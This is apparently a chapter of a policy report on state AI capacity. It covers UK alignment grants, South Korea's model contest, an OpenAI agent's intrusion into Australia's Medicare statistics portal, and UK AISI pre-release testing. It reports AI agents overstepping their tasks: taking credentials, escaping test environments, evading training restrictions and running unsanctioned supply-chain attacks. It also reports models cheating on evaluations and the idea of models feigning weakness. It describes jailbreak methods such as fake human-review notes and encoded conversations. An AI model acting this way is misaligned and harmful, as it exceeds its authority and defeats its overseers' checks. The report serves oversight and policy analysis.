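If 1 percent of the AI's answers are wrong, 300 random checks have about a 5 percent chance of missing every error, whether the contract depends on ten thousand judgements or a million. The full method also requires the AI to prove that it asked the right questions and to commit to its answers in advance. It cannot cover every task, because earlier work proved that no such method exists for calculations in which a single wrong answer changes the result.

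Economists have also used the money to study how a developer should treat a model that hides its abilities. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, borrow from the theory of auctions, where a seller sets rules that lead bidders to reveal what they know. A capable model can pretend to be weak by failing a test on purpose, but a weak model cannot pass a test that is beyond it. In their simplest case, the best action depends on a fact about the world, θ. The person and the AI value an action a as follows:

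Person: −(a − θ)²
AI: −(a − θ − b)²

The AI's favourite action is θ + b, where b measures how far its aims are from the person's. If more capable models have a smaller b, the developer can promise more freedom to models that pass harder tests, and a capable model gains nothing by hiding its ability. If more capable models have a larger b, a model that showed its ability would face tighter limits, so it would pretend to be weak and the tests would reveal nothing useful. The best policy is then to give every model the same limited permissions.

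Bergemann and colleagues call the paper preliminary and its setting oversimplified, and nobody has measured b in a real model. Still, the paper is a warning for developers who use tests to decide how much freedom to give a model, because in its theory this works only if stronger models are also better aligned.

### South Korea's elimination contest

The Korean science ministry launched its Independent AI Foundation Model project in June 2025, aiming for a Korean model with at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's best. In August 2025 it chose five of fifteen teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, the start-up Upstage and NC AI, the AI business of the games company NCSoft. It planned to drop one team every six months, according to The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*, and to give the others chips, data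 and help with hiring.

The sums were modest at first. Each team was to get 10 billion won in shared datasets and 2.8 billion for specialised data, or about $9.5 million altogether, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *South Korea Selects Five Consortia for Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project*. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, which were competing themselves, also supplied leased chips to the other three teams.

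In January 2026 the ministry dropped two teams, Naver Cloud and NC AI, instead of one. The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) attributes the outcome to a rule that the models had to be original. Naver's model processed images with a component from Alibaba's Qwen, which was a problem for a project meant to reduce dependence on foreign models. The rule is strict, because developers everywhere reuse one another's open components, and a team that has to build everything itself has less time and computing power to improve its model.

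The ministry then held an extra round to fill the empty place and chose Motif Technologies, a start-up it had not chosen the year before. In August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif, although its model had the highest score of the four remaining teams on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of many tests. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) gives the scores that explain the elimination.

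| Part of the evaluation | Points available | Average of the four teams | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Expert reviewers | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

Users had the fewest points to give, but their scores varied most between teams and so had the most effect on the ranking. The user panel consisted of 49 people who work with AI and about 185 members of the public. Motif had designed its own architecture, but users apparently found its model less useful. Giving users this much influence is defensible when choosing a model for public offices, but it is strange here because the ministry had defined its target by performance.

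Motif scored 47, about three-quarters of the best Claude Opus model's 63. A Korean model would have needed about 60 to reach 95 percent of 63. Money Today gives the required score as 57, which would be 95 percent of 60, but all three American leaders scored above 60. The gap is large on either figure, though index points are only a rough guide to how much less useful a model is.

The goal also moved, because the ministry defined it by comparison with models released in the previous six months, Particle.news reports. A team could therefore improve steadily and still fall behind. *South Korea advances three teams to final stage of sovereign AI-model project* (Yoo, 2026) reports that the ministry said in August that Korean models were narrowing the gap with the leaders. Its vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, later said that the gap had widened since Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April. Both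 statements could be true if they start from different dates, but the second matters more for a project that aimed at 95 percent.

The three remaining teams are LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. The Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026) reported that the ministry promised them 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Even if each team gets 1,000, and each chip is a little over twice as fast as an H100, a team would need about twenty years for the training run that would take Isambard eight years.

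### One model instead of five teams

In October the ministry confirmed a separate programme to develop a frontier model, to begin in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). Of this, 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion for training data (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The 3.9 trillion won comes to about $290,000 per chip, so it probably covers much more than the chips. Private investors must match the government's money. The government would buy shares instead of giving a grant, so that the public can benefit from any profits.

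The ministry can choose a lead developer only after parliament approves the budget in December, and could do so as early as February, according to The Standard's *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model*. The ministry also plans to pick the last two teams in the original contest that month.

Many people in the Korean industry call the elimination contest a failure. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*, Ryu defends it by saying that Korea was very short of chips a year earlier and few companies were trying to build their own models. He credits the contest with helping a Korean model reach third place in the world on Artificial Analysis rankings. He was presumably comparing countries, since at least three American models scored above 60.

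His argument about uncertainty is stronger. The ministry did not know in 2025 who could build the best Korean model, and it turned down the company whose model later had the highest index score. If it had backed only one company then, it would probably have chosen the wrong one. But splitting scarce chips among several teams keeps each of them from attempting a large training run, and the computing time used by the losing teams can't be recovered. With 4.7 trillion won at stake, the government now has to choose a single winner anyway, although it knows more about the candidates.

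Critics also worry that the two programmes will pay for the same work. In The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026), Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University warns against buying the same datasets twice and suggests upgrading existing models. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects users to prefer the frontier model if it succeeds, which would weaken the case for the original project's model. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, replies that the original project will serve industry and public offices, while the frontier model will address cyberattacks and hard scientific problems.

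Bae's division makes sense if the two kinds of model differ. A hospital may want a small model that it can run cheaply on its own machines, where a frontier model would be wasteful. But developers often train small models on the answers of their largest one, so the frontier team could probably make good small models too. The ministry could save money by requiring that team to share its data and let the contest's winners train on its model's answers.

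### Why the amount is not everything

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024. The Alignment Project's whole budget would have covered less than three days of this computing, and the proposed Korean investment would have covered about eight months. OpenAI's spending has grown since then.

This comparison matters to South Korea because the country wants to build the same kind of product as OpenAI. Ryu's ministry consulted about ten experts from major AI companies in May and June, and they reportedly agreed that South Korea needed investment on a much larger scale.

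Britain's funding for alignment research is better compared with what others spend on the same problem. Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of such work, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Britain's initial £15 million was therefore a large addition to a small field. Much of this work also needs little computing power. A proof about checking contracts requires a few mathematicians, and once it is published, every developer can use it for free.

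Companies are likely to spend too little on alignment research whose results anyone can use. A developer that pays for a general method of checking AI systems bears the whole cost, while its competitors share the benefit. It has a stronger reason to pay for research that improves its own model or that it can keep secret. A state has less reason to mind if foreign companies benefit from research it paid for, as long as their models become safer.

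### Inspect and what developers have adopted

Inspect is the clearest example of a publicly funded tool that developers use. AISI's own engineers wrote it and released it as open-source software in April 2024. A tester gives Inspect a set of tasks, a method for running a model on them and a rule for scoring the answers. The same test can then run on models from different companies. According to UK AISI's list of releases, the institute has since added dozens of ready-made tests, tools for running AI agents safely in isolation and software for reading the long records that agents produce.

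Anthropic used Inspect to build Petri, a program for finding bad behaviour in models, which it released in October 2025. METR, an American non-profit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, moved its measurements to Inspect for the version it published in January 2026. Both organisations had alternatives, including OpenAI's testing software, so their choice is good evidence that Inspect is useful.

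Anthropic's use of Inspect is weaker evidence of influence. The company would almost certainly have tested its models without Inspect, and the software does not determine what the company tests or when a result should stop a release. Britain gains a common format, which makes it easier for AISI, companies and academics to run one another's tests and check the results. Britain cannot use Inspect to pressure anyone, because anyone may copy the code and keep using it. For the same reason, no foreign government can take Inspect away from Britain.

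The Alignment Project itself has less to show. No developer appears to have publicly credited one of its papers with a change to a model or training method. There may have been too little time, and companies often change their training without announcing it. The midtraining paper is a good test. If developers that use the technique start publishing how they check for contradictory examples, or let outsiders repeat the experiment on the developers' own training recipes, the grant will have had a visible effect.

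South Korea's funding has changed what Korean companies do. The originality rule led them to build more of their models themselves, and Upstage earned high marks partly for running its model on chips from FuriosaAI, a Korean designer. There is no sign that the funding has affected foreign developers. Korea's strongest influence over them probably comes from Samsung and SK Hynix, which make much of the fast memory inside AI chips, including Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, counts both among the most important companies in the AI supply chain.

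### Paying for work that would have happened anyway

Public money achieves nothing if a company would have done the same work without it. LG and Naver had been building large language models since 2021, so the Korean government was partly paying them to continue. Motif has said it will keep developing models after its elimination. The ministry withdrew support from three companies, and if their next models keep pace with those of the teams still in the contest, the subsidy probably made little difference. Motif's high score after joining late already suggests this.

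Ryu's best reply is that chips were so scarce in 2025 that even willing companies could not get enough. This argument is more convincing for a start-up like Upstage than for SK Telecom, which had chips to lease.

Britain has less reason to worry that its grants to academics pay for research that would have happened anyway, because academics rarely have other money for such work. AISI runs another scheme, the Challenge Fund, which gives up to £200,000 per project and asks applicants for research that would not happen without the grant, according to UK AISI's *Grants*. Applicants can easily claim this, but a funder can seldom check it. Following up the rejected applicants would provide better evidence, as it would for AIRR's free computing time.

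The companies' contributions could also influence what the fund studies. OpenAI provides about a fifth of a fund that studies the dangers of products like its own, and Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) linked the pledge to questions about digital sovereignty. The midtraining paper is reassuring, because it criticises a method that two of the fund's backers have written about, but it would be harder to notice if the fund avoided a topic its backers disliked. OpenAI could also stop contributing at any time, which gives AISI a reason to keep it content.

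### Where the researchers go

Developers can usually pay far more than a university or a government, so states risk training researchers who then leave for those companies. There appears to be no public count of how many people have left AISI or its grantees for a developer. People also move in the other direction, and AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

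For example, its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, was at OpenAI in 2018 when he, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei (who now runs Anthropic) proposed AI debate. When Irving later joined AISI, he brought the idea with him, and it became a public research programme. The AISI team published open questions about debate, and Chen and colleagues at MIT worked on one of them.

Researchers who join a company may do more to change it than any paper, because they can see private methods that outsiders cannot and argue about them with colleagues. Andrew Koh, who wrote the paper on hidden abilities with Bergemann and Morris, already works at both Columbia University and Google DeepMind. But a government cannot direct researchers who have left, and if the best all leave, it will struggle to choose good projects or judge what developers tell it.

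## Security: Australia's Medicare breach and the protection of AI models

In September 2026 OpenAI told the Australian government that one of the company's AI agents had got into non-public files on a government health website three months earlier. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI had asked this one to research public spending on medicines. Nobody in the Australian government had noticed the intrusion, and no Australian law appears to have required OpenAI to report it.

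### What the agent reached

The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which researchers use to look up totals from Australia's public health insurance programme. On 18 June an experimental OpenAI model, running without the full safeguards of the company's public products, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics from the site and wrote files to it, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records. The portal does not hold individual records, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

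OpenAI's models also collected material from three other public bodies. They obtained website configuration and logs from the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales, and survey totals and configuration data from Victoria's health department. The material from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare appears to have been public already.

Officials had to revise their understanding of the breach as OpenAI's account changed. In its first email to the government, OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this eight days later. OpenAI's fuller account at the end of September listed credentials among what the model had accessed. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had also described the contact with the other three bodies as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare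 web portal*. That description now looks too reassuring in the cases of New South Wales and Victoria.

### Who knew, and when

On 23 November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct the timeline, in Australian time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, before dawn | The agent gets into the portal (still 18 June in the United States) |
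| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, see the email about 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline |
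| 19 September | The offices of the prime minister and other ministers, the national cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute find out |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's announcement reaches Australians |

The Australian government learned of the breach 83 days after it happened. OpenAI may not have known about it for the first 54 days, and found it only because it was reviewing old training and test runs after a separate incident in July. It then spent 29 days "validating and investigating the facts" before telling the government. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October that the company should have shared partial information sooner.

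Australia might never have found the breach by itself. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed at the hearing that it "might not have been discovered" without the email. This is a poor result, because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considers attacks by current AI models noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The most likely explanation is that an old portal holding harmless statistics got little monitoring.

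Once the agency had read the email, its technical staff did well. They confirmed the flaw within four days, including a weekend, and took the portal offline about half an hour after telling the Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber defence agency. The rest of the government found out more slowly. The AI Safety Institute, the government's own specialists, heard of it only after someone in the minister's office texted to ask whether the agency had contacted them.

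### What Australia could demand

At first Australia could only ask for cooperation. A Services Australia official planned to "seek agreement" that OpenAI would publish nothing about the breach without the agency's consent. Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026) reports that the head of the Signals Directorate said in September that it learned of escaped agents mainly from the press and voluntary conversations. High-level contact did not help either. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's summary, reports that Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived.

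Australian law prohibits computer intrusions, but it is unclear how the law applies when a company's software breaks in without anyone at the company intending it. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties. The federal police told the inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

Publicity gave the government more influence. Officials had privately rated the incident "low impact" and told the minister it had no regulatory implications. After Albanese announced it and complained to Altman, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It also promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). Kwon then travelled from the United States to answer the committee's questions.

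OpenAI had commercial reasons to keep Australian politicians on its side. It is helping to build a huge data centre outside Sydney (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026). It has also told the same parliamentary committee that Australia would need to change its copyright law to attract AI training. OpenAI would probably have sent only a written apology to a country whose land or market it did not want.

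Some of OpenAI's other changes had little to do with Australia. By October it had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. It had also reportedly set itself a deadline of six business days to publish incidents that were ready for disclosure, or twelve if they needed a minor investigation. OpenAI was already under pressure for disclosing incidents slowly. Reuters had found that its officials knew about a separate incident in Germany for weeks before acknowledging it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

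Australia still depends on OpenAI to find any further cases. The company says it is searching about 50 petabytes of records, using around 7,000 GPUs at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has fewer GPUs than that. A government could not repeat the search with computing power alone, because only OpenAI has the records.

### The law Australia now plans

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned in September. It published the recommendations but not the review. Albanese also announced an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties".

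According to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), frontier developers operating in Australia would have six duties:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- publish their safety and security frameworks
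- adapt as standards change

The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. There is no draft bill yet, and the government has not said which models the duties would cover or when they would start.

The review also asked officials to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, but did not commit the government to creating one. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the proposed wording, under which a company would commit the offence if its model does harm and the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors would have to prove only that the company had been careless, not that it intended the harm.

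A duty for developers to report incidents within three days of discovering them would have cut 26 days from the 83-day delay. Only better monitoring, by OpenAI or by Services Australia, could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach.

A strict duty could also discourage companies from looking for incidents, because they would only have to report the ones they found. The review therefore suggested exploring protection for developers that come forward, modelled on existing limits on how Australian agencies may use what companies tell them about cyberattacks. Piper Alderman notes that the government's announcement did not address such protection. OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Their support makes the duty easier to pass, but also suggests that neither expects it to be much of a burden.

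### Why developers care about a state's security

The planned law would require developers to let outsiders evaluate their models. This can mean handing over their most valuable assets to a government, including unreleased models and sometimes the models' weights. Spies who cannot get these from the developer may find it easier to steal them from the evaluator.

A state that wants to examine models closely has to show that it can protect them. The Medicare breach was bad publicity for Australia on this point. The same concern led the United States to attach security conditions to the chips it sells to the United Arab Emirates.

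In 2024 *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND, proposed a common scale of five security levels for protecting AI models. It defined each level by the strongest attacker that the level should keep out, and gave a rough budget for each attacker.

| Level | Attacker the defences should stop | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
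| 2 | A skilled professional looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on a routine operation | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion |

RAND thought in 2024 that developers could not reach its fifth security level without help from national security agencies. Its scale is still useful because it describes attackers, whose aims have not changed, but their budgets now buy more. A full attempt by an AI model to attack the National Cyber Security Centre's simulated company network cost £65, and at that price RAND's second category of attacker could pay for more than 100. No public model had completed the attack from start to finish, so a human professional was still the greater danger.

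Developers have since adopted parts of the scale. Google's 2025 safety framework used RAND's levels to specify how well the company should protect models with particular dangerous abilities. Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025 to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, and said that the measures were not meant to stop sophisticated state attackers. No frontier developer appears to have shown publicly that it meets the fourth level.

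Some governments have long protected secrets from foreign intelligence services, experience that most technology companies lack. But a frontier model is harder to isolate than a secret file, which can stay on an offline computer in a locked room, because the model is useful only when people can send it questions and read the answers. A state can run a model on its own systems for its own staff, as the Pentagon does with Claude, but few smaller states have classified networks with enough AI chips to do the same.

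### What a tester can be given

The best recent guide to the risks of testing is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026). Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, after consulting 39 experts. They distinguish three depths of access.

With black-box access, a tester sends the model questions and sees only the answers. This is enough to check whether a model will help with a cyberattack. The developer keeps the weights, but a tester may discover a way around the model's safeguards, and a leak of that method would help attackers. Someone who collects enough answers can also train a cheaper model to imitate the original, which RUSI calls capability reconstruction.

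Grey-box access also gives the tester a limited view inside the model. The tester might see logits, the scores the model gives to each possible next piece of text, or activations, the numbers it computes along the way. These can show things the final answer doesn't, for example that the model gave a wrong answer while scoring the right one highly. They also give anyone trying to imitate the model much more to copy.

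White-box access includes the weights, the model's design, its training data and the developer's internal documents. A tester can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and see what it can do without them. If the weights leak, however, the developer cannot recall the model.

RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix goes into more detail. It divides access into six types, from simple questioning to entry into the developer's computing infrastructure, and rates the severity of seven risks for each:

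- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- tampering with the model
- getting round its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

The last two need no access to the weights and no special skill. A tester's forgotten account can undo expensive protections elsewhere, and closing it when the test ends costs almost nothing. Hurel and colleagues recommend many such measures, including giving each tester only the access a task requires, and assign each one to the developer, the tester or both.

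The ratings depend on the judgement of workshop participants because there are few public cases to count. Google supported the work and has an interest in how much access testers get, although the experts also included independent testers and academics. A bigger limitation for governments is that the matrix covers only companies and independent researchers, and leaves out testing by government regulators, which Australia now plans to require.

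A government can get white-box access in two ways. Its staff can work on the developer's machines, where the developer can watch them and end the test. Or the developer can send a copy of the model to a government facility, which gives the state more independence but makes it responsible for guarding the weights.

To find out what secure facilities would require, the British government has published a call for information on secure AI infrastructure, asking industry and researchers how to protect AI systems and their weights. The call does not commit ministers to any action or fund a building. But if developers trusted such a facility, the AI Security Institute could more easily ask for deeper access than its voluntary agreements now give it.

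### When tests escape

Security also has to stop models from escaping their test environments. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment it believed was isolated. The models reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which investigated the incident, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

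Woodward and Rogoyski object to press reports that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue". They argue that the models followed OpenAI's instructions to find complicated ways through computer systems, and they blame the people who removed the safeguards and did not isolate the test properly. This is a fair account of who was responsible for the Hugging Face incident. It fits the Medicare breach less well, because OpenAI had given that model a research question and expected it to use published statistics. Better isolation would have prevented the breach, but the model also did something its task did not call for.

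Government testers have had the same problem. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about one run in twelve, and models in its tests also reached outside systems. OpenAI has reviewed billions of runs but published no comparable rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether models escape the institute's tests more often than the companies' tests, or whether the institute was more careless. The institute's figures do give a sense of how often a small, expert team can expect the problem.

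OpenAI responded to the July incident by pausing some of its training for two weeks in August. Anthropic stopped external hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI's pause did not solve the problem. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September another OpenAI agent got past restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other work in which its most capable models use tools. It also told the Australian inquiry that it now devotes a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power to alignment.

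A government that tests AI models should assume that a model will try things nobody asked for, keep the test off the internet unless the test needs it, monitor outgoing traffic, and tell outsiders quickly when something escapes. Australia plans to require this of developers, and its own AI Safety Institute will have to meet the same standard if it runs hacking tests.

### How much can a smaller state do?

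Woodward and Rogoyski argue that any organisation can practise containment on its own systems without owning a frontier model. Australia's Department of Home Affairs similarly advises agencies that they do not need the most advanced models to stay protected and should concentrate on the Signals Directorate's existing list of basic measures, iTnews reports in *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*.

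Security is cheaper than a frontier model. Running Kimi K3 in a small, isolated test facility would take about 70 H100 chips. At roughly $30,000 each, they would cost $2.1 million, less than a thousandth of South Korea's planned investment in one model. The building, guards and vetted staff would cost much more than the chips, but most rich countries could still afford the total.

The security measures on the Signals Directorate's list are affordable and well known, but they are hard to apply to every old system in a large government, year after year. ANAO, Australia's national audit office, examined how Services Australia handled cyber incidents in 2024 and found the arrangements only "partly effective", according to Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*. The agency accepted all ten of ANAO's recommendations, but two years later it missed an intrusion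 for almost three months and left the warning unread for a day and a half.

Staffing is another limit. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes Prins Ralston asking about the people who would test models under the new law: "Where are those people in the plan?" Ralston runs the Australian Computer Society, which publishes the magazine and represents technology workers, so the society would gain from more hiring. The question is still a good one, because AI developers and banks also want to hire the people who can secure a test facility.

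For a smaller state, basic security is probably the most achievable of the capacities that matter for AI, and it is useful whether or not any developer cooperates. The high security a developer would want before handing over model weights is much harder to achieve, and probably realistic only for states with strong intelligence agencies. Australia has one, the Australian Signals Directorate.

Neither kind of security obliges a developer to do anything. A well-protected Medicare portal would have kept the agent out, but it would not have given the Australian government a say in how OpenAI trains the next one. This is one reason Australian security agencies want OpenAI and Anthropic to train models in Australia, which they say would bring the government "access and influence". Training there would give Australia legal authority over the site, as the UAE has over Stargate. It would also bring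 unreleased model weights into the country, which would give foreign spies a new reason to target Australia.

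## The UK AI Security Institute: influence through testing

Australia plans a law that would make developers let outsiders examine their models, but Britain has had such access since early 2024 without one. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before release under voluntary agreements. In September 2026 Anthropic did not give the institute access to one of its new models, and the White House reportedly asked American developers to hold back others. The institute regained access in October. This interruption is the best evidence so far of how much influence a state's expertise gives it when the companies' own government objects.

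### What the institute holds

The British government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It renamed the institute in February 2025 and added a team on criminal misuse, according to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff, up from about 30 in May 2024. It also has priority access to Britain's public supercomputers, including Isambard-AI.

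Some of the institute's leaders came from the organisations it deals with. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. Adam Beaumont, who was interim director before Henry de Zoete took over in 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

The institute's agreements with developers are voluntary. UK AISI lists a research agreement with Google DeepMind from December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft from May 2026, alongside its longer collaborations with OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI cannot legally compel a company to share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), and it cannot block a release. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, agreed when an MP put this to him in July 2026, according to the transcript of the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial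 Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

Developers get expert testing in return. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes how specialists from the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies work with the institute. They can help its testers judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is dangerous, which a private contractor may not know enough to do. A developer can also tell customers and politicians that a government has examined its model.

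AISI's American counterpart, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recently renamed to include the words "Super Intelligence", gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Yet the US government has much more influence over the developers, because they are American companies.

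### From access to report

A test begins when a developer gives AISI an unreleased version of a model. The testers usually need more access than an ordinary user gets. They run the model with the developer's safeguards off to find out how dangerous it could be, and with the safeguards on to try to defeat them. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits Anthropic and OpenAI with providing non-public tools and details of how their safeguards work. By July 2026 AISI was also testing the monitors that companies use internally to watch their own AI systems.

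The hacking tests range from short puzzles, in which the model has to break into a program and find hidden text, to attacks on simulated company networks that take dozens of steps. Other tests measure whether a model helps untrained people do laboratory work in biology and chemistry.

A raw score from such a test can overstate or understate a model's skill. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Cheating can make a model look more skilled than it is, so testers have to read the records of what it did. They also limit how much computing a model may use on each task, and AISI has found that models can solve harder tasks when the limit is higher. A low score may therefore mean only that the model reached the limit.

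Tests of safeguards depend even more on time. Testers look for a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the time AISI's experts needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase.

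That is good news about the safeguards, but it makes a short test less informative. If testers have the same chance of success in every hour they work, then:

Chance of finding a jailbreak = 1 − e^(−t/T)

Here t is the number of hours testers spend and T is the average number of hours needed to find a jailbreak. If T was ten minutes for the older model, a 40-fold increase makes it just under seven hours, and one tester working for eight hours would have a 70 percent chance of finding a jailbreak. After another 40-fold increase, the same eight hours would give a 3 percent chance, and reaching 95 percent would take about 800 hours, or twenty testers for a full week. The formula is only a rough guide because real testers learn as they go, but a developer that keeps its testing window the same while its safeguards improve gets less assurance from each round of testing.

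Charlie Maynard, a member of the Commons committee, raised this problem in July, saying that AISI had produced only interim results on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing period was shortened. Narayan disputed that the institute had been unable to evaluate the models and offered to send the committee more detail.

After a test, AISI shares its findings with the developer and with national security agencies. The developer decides what to fix and whether to release the model. The public may learn nothing at this stage. When asked in January 2026 which companies had given AISI early access, Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

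OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, but AISI did not report its test results until 28 September, so companies that bought the model in its first three weeks did so without them. AISI found that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people will install. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rate as 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers had switched off OpenAI's hacking classifiers, so customers would probably see less of this behaviour.

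### Fixes that developers have credited to the institute

The most detailed evidence that AISI has changed a product comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which in September 2025 each published an account of their work with the British and American institutes.

Anthropic wrote that government testers fooled an early version of its classifiers by adding notes that falsely claimed a person had already reviewed the text. It patched the flaw. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that hid harmful conversations in an encoded form. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response, because blocking that one method would have left similar ones open. It did not say which country's testers found each flaw, so Britain's share of the credit is unclear.

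OpenAI was more specific, saying that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI responded by making engineering fixes, changing how it enforced its policies and training its classifiers further. But American testers found the most alarming flaw OpenAI described, which could have let an attacker take over the computer that ChatGPT Agent was using.

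These accounts are believable because companies rarely invent flaws in their own products and AISI confirmed the collaboration. But the companies chose which flaws to describe, and outsiders cannot check the fixes. Even AISI cannot always check them. Maynard told the July hearing that AISI had been unable to verify whether the final version of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked.

It is also hard to know what the companies would have done without AISI. They pay private testers and have their own reasons to stop jailbreaks, which embarrass them and can bring in regulators. They would probably have fixed any of these flaws if a contractor had found them. AISI's contribution was to find flaws others had missed, or to find them sooner. The 40-fold improvement in safeguards does not show how much difference AISI made, because companies were also spending more on their own protections over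 the same period. In December 2025, the safeguards on every system AISI had tested could still be bypassed in some way, and their strength varied between companies.

There appears to be no public case of an AISI finding delaying or stopping a release. AISI had helped test the safeguards on Fable 5, but Amazon's researchers still found a way round them. One missed technique does not mean the testing was poor, but AISI testing does not guarantee that a model's safeguards will hold.

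### The autumn of 2026

Official statements and anonymous reports are easy to confuse in this episode, so the table keeps them apart.

| Date | Event | Who is behind the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to AISI | The Financial Times reported it first, and AISI's director later confirmed it |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra, which AISI has already tested | The Cabinet Office and AISI's director |
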